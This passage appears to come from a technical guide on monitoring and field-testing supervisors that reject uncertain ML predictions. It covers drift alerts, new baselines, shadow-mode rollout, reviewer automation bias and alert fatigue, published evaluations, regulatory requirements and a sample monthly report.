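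The last result was certain in advance, because the signals don't use labels and the inputs were identical. The first is less impressive than it looks, because the signals detected a harmless change. In the first month of added noise, the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The experiment used a single dataset, artificial drift and three of the seven kinds of signal that Solozobov describes. Solozobov advises operators to obtain true labels at intervals shorter than the longest time they could tolerate an undetected failure, and this advice doesn't depend on the score.

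### After an alert

An alert shows that missed errors have become more common, but not why. The operator should first rule out a change in the labelling, since a new reviewer or a revised guideline can raise the measured rate by itself. They should then label a new random sample. The sample that triggered the alert is likely to exaggerate the problem, because a sample that happens to contain unusually many missed errors is more likely to trigger an alert.

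The missed-error rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the supervisor accepts, so either the model or the supervisor can cause it to rise. It can also rise because the mix of inputs changes, even if the model and the supervisor work as before. Suppose the 10,000 inputs in the example are 8,000 day images and 2,000 night images, with missed-error rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. If night images become half of the inputs, the overall rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%. The table compares this with two other ways of reaching 3%.

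| | Model's error rate | Recall | Rejection rate | Precision | Missed errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 70% | 13% | 27% | 150 |
| Worse model | 10% | 70% | 16% | 44% | 300 |
| Worse supervisor | 5% | 40% | 11.5% | 17% | 300 |
| More night images | 8.8% | 66% | 14.9% | 39% | 300 |

Precision is the most convenient measure to check, because reviewers already label the rejected predictions. It rises if the model gets worse and falls if the supervisor gets worse. It barely distinguishes a worse model from a changed mix of day and night images, but the operator can tell these apart by checking whether the missed-error rate has changed within each group. If neither rate has changed, weighting them by the old mix gives 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5.5% = 1.5%, the original figure. This check may need extra labels, because a random sample of 300 of the original inputs would contain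 only about three missed errors among the night images and one among the day images.

Each cause needs a different response. If the model has got worse, it needs retraining or repair. If the supervisor has got worse, the operator should check whether the uncertainty score still ranks errors above correct predictions. If it does, a new threshold may be enough; otherwise, the supervisor needs a new score. If there are more night images, retraining on the old data would achieve little, and the operator might set a separate threshold for night images or send them to people.

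Xu's work on mortgages shows how easily a changed environment can be mistaken for a worse model. The model predicts which borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more borrowers repay early, but the model may still be just as good at identifying them. To tell the two situations apart, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether the model's scores identify the loans that are repaid early. More early repayments than predicted are a reason to adjust the overall level of the predictions, while a weaker link between scores and repayments is a reason to review the model.

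To see how much the distinction matters, Xu kept that link fixed and redrew which loans were repaid early each month. This reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in a regularly retrained model's AUROC in the development period and 70% in later data, although the 95% intervals were wide (57% to 100% and 48% to 100%). So most of the movement in AUROC was not evidence that the model had changed.

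Distinguishing a weakened link from a shift in the general level makes detection slow. In a simulation with 4,000 loans a month, one of Xu's tests detected a severe weakening of the link in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A simpler test took 16 months, but it also raised an alert in 81% of runs in which only the general level had shifted. An operator who can't wait 45 months could use a faster check to raise the alert and then determine which change had occurred.

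### Starting a new baseline

When the team changes the model or the threshold, the old nominal risk and running average no longer describe the system, so the team should measure a new nominal risk and restart the running average from the first period. Otherwise, the test for a change can raise an alert when the model has improved. This happened in Xu's results with the regularly retrained model in January 2005, the month of its first retraining after the checks began.

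A team can sometimes set a new baseline using labels it already has. If only the threshold has changed, the team can apply the new threshold to the recorded scores of its randomly sampled, labelled cases and recount the missed errors. If the model has changed, the team can run the new one on the stored inputs, as long as reviewers recorded the correct answer and not just whether the old prediction was right. Either way, the labelled cases must reflect current conditions, and the team should exclude any that it used to train the new model or choose the new threshold.

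Every restart also brings a new error budget. With a 5% budget for each version and four versions a year, the chance of a false alert during the year can approach 20%. A team that wants to keep that chance at 5% can give each version 1.25%, but alerts will then be slower.

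## Running a field assessment

Labelled samples from production show how often a supervisor is right, but the effect of a rejection also depends on people, queues and equipment, which the samples don't cover. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar concern about AI-enabled medical devices. Many manufacturers test these devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, and the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) points out that such tests aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a working clinic, where patients, staff habits and clinical guidelines change.

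### What only use in the field can show

A test set contains the problems its creators thought to include, such as fog, noise and blur. It probably won't contain a redesigned form or a cracked lens until someone has seen one in production, so the error rate in production may be quite different from the error rate on the test set.

Field use also shows how much review work the supervisor creates, including daily peaks that a monthly average would not show. Suppose the inputs in the 10,000-input example arrive over 20 working days, and each of the 1,300 reviews takes three minutes. The average load is 65 reviews a day, or a little over three hours, which one person can manage. If a faulty camera triples the rejection rate to 39% one day, the same person has 195 reviews, or nearly ten hours of work, and will have to hurry, leave cases waiting or approve some unread.

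Test data also can't show whether the fallback helps. An error counts as caught in the recall figure once the supervisor rejects the prediction, even if the fallback then fails. For example, the reviewer may agree with the model's mistake, or a car that stops may be hit from behind.

### From shadow mode to full use

A team can introduce a supervisor in three stages, and should write down the conditions for moving on before it sees any results.

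| Stage | What the team records | What it can measure | What justifies moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Prediction, score, intended decision, versions of the model and threshold, and labels for random samples | Recall, precision, false alarm rate and expected workload | Precision clearly above break-even, tolerable missed errors, and enough staff for the busiest days |
| Limited release | The same, plus waiting times, reviewers' answers, final actions and outcomes | Reviewer accuracy, the real cost of the fallback, and harm with and without the supervisor | The fallback prevents more harm than it causes, at a workload that reviewers can sustain |
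| Full use | The same, with continued random sampling of accepted cases | Changes in missed errors, precision and workload | Nothing further, but an alert can send the system back a stage |

In shadow mode, the supervisor scores every input and the software records its decisions, but the system still uses every prediction. Because nothing depends on those decisions, the team can compare several supervisors and thresholds on the same inputs. The team can estimate all the rates that need labels by labeling random samples of the inputs the supervisor would accept and of those it would reject. In the example, labels for 100 sampled rejections are enough to show that precision is well above break-even.

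Recording a supervisor's decisions without acting on them is acceptable only if the system is safe enough without a supervisor. A hospital shouldn't let a new model diagnose patients unsupervised just to measure its supervisor, but it can run both in shadow mode. Doctors diagnose patients as before, while the software records the model's predictions and what the supervisor would have done. The doctors' diagnoses then serve as labels. Some of these labels may be wrong, and a doctor who knew the model's prediction might have made a different diagnosis.

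In a limited release, the supervisor acts on only some of the inputs. Choosing these at random is better than choosing one site, because a hospital that volunteers may have easier patients or keener staff. If the supervisor acts on a random fifth of the 10,000 inputs, it should reject about 260 predictions, 70 of them wrong. If reviewers correct 56 of those 70, the 95% interval for the share they correct runs from about 69% to 88%. A sample of this size is enough for a first judgement of the fallback, but is unlikely to be enough to assess rare, serious harm.

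A team can divide this stage into smaller steps. Naveed and colleagues recommend that automated responses to problems start as suggestions to an operator, then run with human approval, and become automatic only after the team has shown that they are correct. A supervisor could likewise start by displaying a warning next to the prediction, then reject predictions only when a person confirms each rejection, and later reject them on its own.

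Once the supervisor is in full use, the team still needs to check a random sample of accepted cases, using a method that allows for repeated analysis and late labels.

### The outcome that a rejection hides

Once the supervisor rejects a prediction and acts, nobody sees what that prediction would have led to. Naveed and colleagues describe this as a label removed by corrective action.

Acting on a system's warnings can distort an assessment by preventing the events the system predicted. *Deploying Machine Learning Models for Public Policy* (2018) describes an early intervention system for police officers in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. Suppose such a system flags an officer, the department arranges extra training, and no incident follows. The training may have prevented one, so a team that counts every such case as a false alarm may underrate the system.

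Shadow mode avoids the problem because the supervisor doesn't intervene. But its results describe the weeks before release, and they become less representative as the inputs change. The team can't easily return to shadow mode after release, since that would withdraw a protection people have come to rely on.

Logging rejected predictions and labelling them later takes fewer resources, and the team can continue it indefinitely. It works whenever the correct answer doesn't depend on what the system did. A photograph shows a stop sign whether or not the car stopped, so a person can check the model's answer a week later. For a prediction about the future, such as whether a patient will deteriorate, later labelling fails if the fallback changed the treatment. Later labelling also shows only whether the prediction was wrong, not whether the car would have hit anyone. A simulator that replays the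 scene may be the best available tool for finding that out.

The most direct remedy is a randomised intervention: the system uses a small random share of the predictions that the supervisor would normally reject. Suppose it uses 10% of the 1,300, or 130 predictions, and about 35 of them are wrong. At $50 an error, minus the $2 saved on each skipped review, the experiment costs roughly $1,500 a month. The team can then compare outcomes in two groups that differ only by chance.

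That comparison may still provide only weak evidence. If only one error in ten leads to real harm, the 130 predictions will produce three or four harmful outcomes. A count of four is compatible with a true average anywhere from one to ten. The experiment is also unacceptable where an error could kill someone.

Randomising only the cases close to the threshold is a useful compromise. If the threshold follows the cost rule, the expected harm from using such a prediction is about equal to the cost of a review, so choosing between the two at random adds almost no expected harm or expense. However, the result applies only to borderline cases, and the supervisor may help most with the clearest ones. Serious errors can also occur near the threshold, so the average isn't the only consideration.

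The team can send a random share of accepted predictions to the fallback and check whether outcomes improve. This is often safer than acting on a random share of rejected predictions. If the fallback is human review, it adds little work beyond the random sampling that the team needs anyway. It is a poor idea if the fallback is an emergency stop.

### A wrong prediction is not yet a failure

A prediction is wrong when it differs from the correct answer. A system failure is a bad result for whoever depends on the system. Many wrong predictions never cause a system failure because something downstream corrects them.

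Suppose the model in the example reads addresses on parcels. It misreads 500 of 10,000, but a second scan at the depot corrects 440 of those, with or without a supervisor. The other 60 parcels go to the wrong city. Many of them carry an old address printed clearly beside the new one, so the model reads the wrong address with high confidence.

| | Wrong predictions | Rejected by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
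| Corrected anyway by the second scan | 440 | 338 |
| Parcel goes to the wrong city | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 500 | 350 |

Recall is still 70% and precision 27%, but the supervisor rejects only 12 of the 60 predictions that matter. If three of those 12 parcels leave before a reviewer checks them, the supervisor prevents nine of the 60 failures, or 15%. Some of the 950 correctly read parcels it holds back may also miss their van, which is a new kind of failure.

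The cost rule gives the wrong answer here if the team treats every misreading as a $50 failure. Preventing nine failures saves $450, while the 1,300 reviews cost $2,600. Using the average harm per error, 60 × $50 / 500 = $6, still overstates the benefit, because the supervisor catches mostly harmless errors and saves an average of only $450 / 350 = $1.29 per catch. H should be the harm avoided per caught error, which a team can learn only by following cases through to their outcomes.

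The team can also work backwards from failures. For each complaint, accident or misdelivery, they find the prediction behind it and check whether the supervisor accepted or rejected it. If most failures trace back to accepted predictions, the supervisor is missing the errors that matter, and if most trace back to rejected ones, the fallback is at fault. Some failures will involve no wrong prediction, so no supervisor of predictions could have prevented them.

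### When the fallback is a tired person

Human review fails in two common ways. Reviewers approve the model's answer too readily, and they stop paying attention after too many false alarms.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the first in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. That 30% error rate is close to the 27% of rejected predictions that are wrong in the running example.

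| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If reviewers in the example performed like the very experienced group, they would correct 159 of the 350 wrong predictions and spoil 168 of the 950 correct ones, leaving the system with slightly more errors than if it had no supervisor. Even a good supervisor can't make up for a bad review process. The comparison is harsh, since radiologists often disagree about these categories even without a computer's suggestion, and most reviewers have an easier job.

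The break-even precision from the cost rule can take this into account. If reviewers correct a share c of the wrong predictions and overturn a share v of the correct ones, the supervisor pays when:

precision > (F / H + v) / (c + v)

With perfect reviewers, c is 1 and v is 0, so break-even precision is the original F / H, or 4%. For the reviewer in the earlier example, who overlooks 20% of wrong predictions and overturns 2% of correct ones, it is 0.06 / 0.82 = 7.3%. With the very experienced radiologists' figures, it is 34%, which is higher than the supervisor's precision.

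In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians whose software displayed reminders during appointments. For each additional reminder in an appointment, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so appointments with many reminders may have differed in other ways, but the data came from ordinary work rather than a laboratory.

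Reviewer fatigue can make a supervisor with lower recall the better choice. Suppose reviewers who face 1,300 rejections a month correct only 210 (60%) of the 350 errors among them. A higher threshold might cut the rejections to 600 and the errors among them to 250. If the reviewers then have time to correct 90% of those errors, they correct 225 while checking less than half as many rejections.

Teams can measure reviewers directly by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. If reviewers correct 32 of 40 planted errors, the estimate of c is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 91%. Teams can estimate v the same way by planting correct predictions. To reduce automatic agreement, they can have reviewers enter their own answers before seeing the model's. This takes longer, so teams should measure F again after the change.

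### The published evidence

Naveed and colleagues found nine live evaluations in their November 2026 review, six from industry and three from universities. Another 24 sources reported an offline or controlled evaluation, of which 22 used stored datasets and two were user studies.

Most of the 45 sources without any formal evaluation are product websites, which partly excuses the omission. Inexperience with real systems doesn't explain it, because the review included only methods that practitioners had developed or used, or that had a record of deployment. That criterion excluded many academic papers on uncertainty scores.

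The review cites four live evaluations as examples, but none is of an uncertainty-based supervisor. One covers the police system described above. Two others cover Data Sentinel, which checks the quality of incoming data, and AlerTiger, which monitors the health of models at LinkedIn. The fourth comes closest because it covers a system that accepts or rejects individual cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, a set of classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block attempts to extract dangerous information. These classifiers judge harmfulness rather than the chance that the chatbot is wrong.

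Sharma and colleagues estimated recall, the share of attacks the classifiers caught, using artificial prompts, on which the success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. They measured side effects on real traffic, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. This division is sensible when real attacks are rare, but the recall estimate holds only if real attacks resemble the artificial ones.

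The text-classification pipeline of Ohata, Mattos and Rego (2023) does record confidence scores, along with requests and predictions, while the host application runs. Naveed and colleagues list its evaluation among those that used datasets, so it doesn't provide the missing field evidence.

Most evaluations in the review measured technical performance, such as accuracy or delay, and few measured the effect on staff or on the business. Even a small published field assessment with honest uncertainty intervals would be a rare contribution. Naveed and colleagues ask future studies to report the setting, the scale, the available signals, how the team chose its thresholds and how much people were involved. They also ask how much effort the alerts caused and whether the responses worked.

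### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected complaints from the field through three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort these into gaps, which are neglected areas, and barriers, which are known obstacles. The lack of good ground-truth data is one of the barriers. The gaps include how to set performance baselines and thresholds, and how people and AI systems influence each other over time.

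Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies, which the document doesn't provide. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a study, even when the study is exempt from the rules on human subjects. Another warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which is a reason not to rely on user feedback for labels. Rao and colleagues wrote mainly with generative AI in mind, but these difficulties apply equally to an image classifier.

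The FDA is still gathering advice. In a request for comment open until December 2025, it asked manufacturers and hospitals which metrics they use in practice, what triggers a closer evaluation, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and how users' behaviour affects performance. It said the request was for discussion only and set no policy. In an earlier draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA gave firmer advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after release.

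In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. It proposes benchmark tests and then confirmation in a clinical setting before release, followed by monitoring in proportion to the risk. This too is a consultation, so manufacturers can't yet treat it as a rule.

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal requirement. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor its operation, report risks to the provider and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 14 covers human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act originally set an August 2026 start date for most high-risk systems, but the European Commission proposed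 a postponement in November 2025, so operators need to check which date applies to theirs.

These articles don't prescribe a minimum recall, a sample size or a shadow period. A team that has to satisfy a regulator must therefore justify its own choices, which is easier if it has recorded them in advance.

### A one-page report

The report below covers one month of the running example. The working reviewers handled all the cases the supervisor rejected. A separate panel, which did not know the supervisor's decisions, labelled the same cases and a random sample of the accepted ones. The ranges are 95% intervals.

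| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and stage | Model and supervisor versions, both unchanged all month; full use |
| Fallback | Human review, about three minutes a case |
| Threshold | Set on validation data for a 10% false alarm rate |
| Inputs | 10,000, of which the supervisor rejected 1,300 (13%) |
| Labels | All 1,300 rejected cases; 300 of the 8,700 accepted cases, drawn at random |
| Errors found | 350 among the rejected cases, 5 in the accepted sample |
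| Precision | 26.9%; random rejection would give about 5% |
| Missed errors | About 145 (47 to 335) |
| Recall | 71% (51% to 88%); random rejection would give 13% |
| False alarm rate | 10% |
| Supervised accuracy | 98.3% (96.2% to 99.5%) |
| Reviewers | Corrected 280 of 350 wrong predictions; overturned 19 of 950 correct ones |
| Workload | 65 hours in the month; 195 reviews on the busiest day, more than one person could finish |
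| Assumed costs | $50 for an error, $2 for a review |
| Saving over the model alone | $10,450, before running costs and the panel's labels |
| Break-even precision | 7.3% with these reviewers |
| System failures prevented | Not measured; the $50 is an estimate, and the team hasn't traced errors to outcomes |
| Conditions not covered | Too few night images to estimate missed errors at night |
| Decision | Keep the supervisor, add a second reviewer for busy days, and trace a sample of errors to their outcomes |
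| Return to limited release if | The monthly check of missed errors raises an alert, or precision falls below 7.3% |
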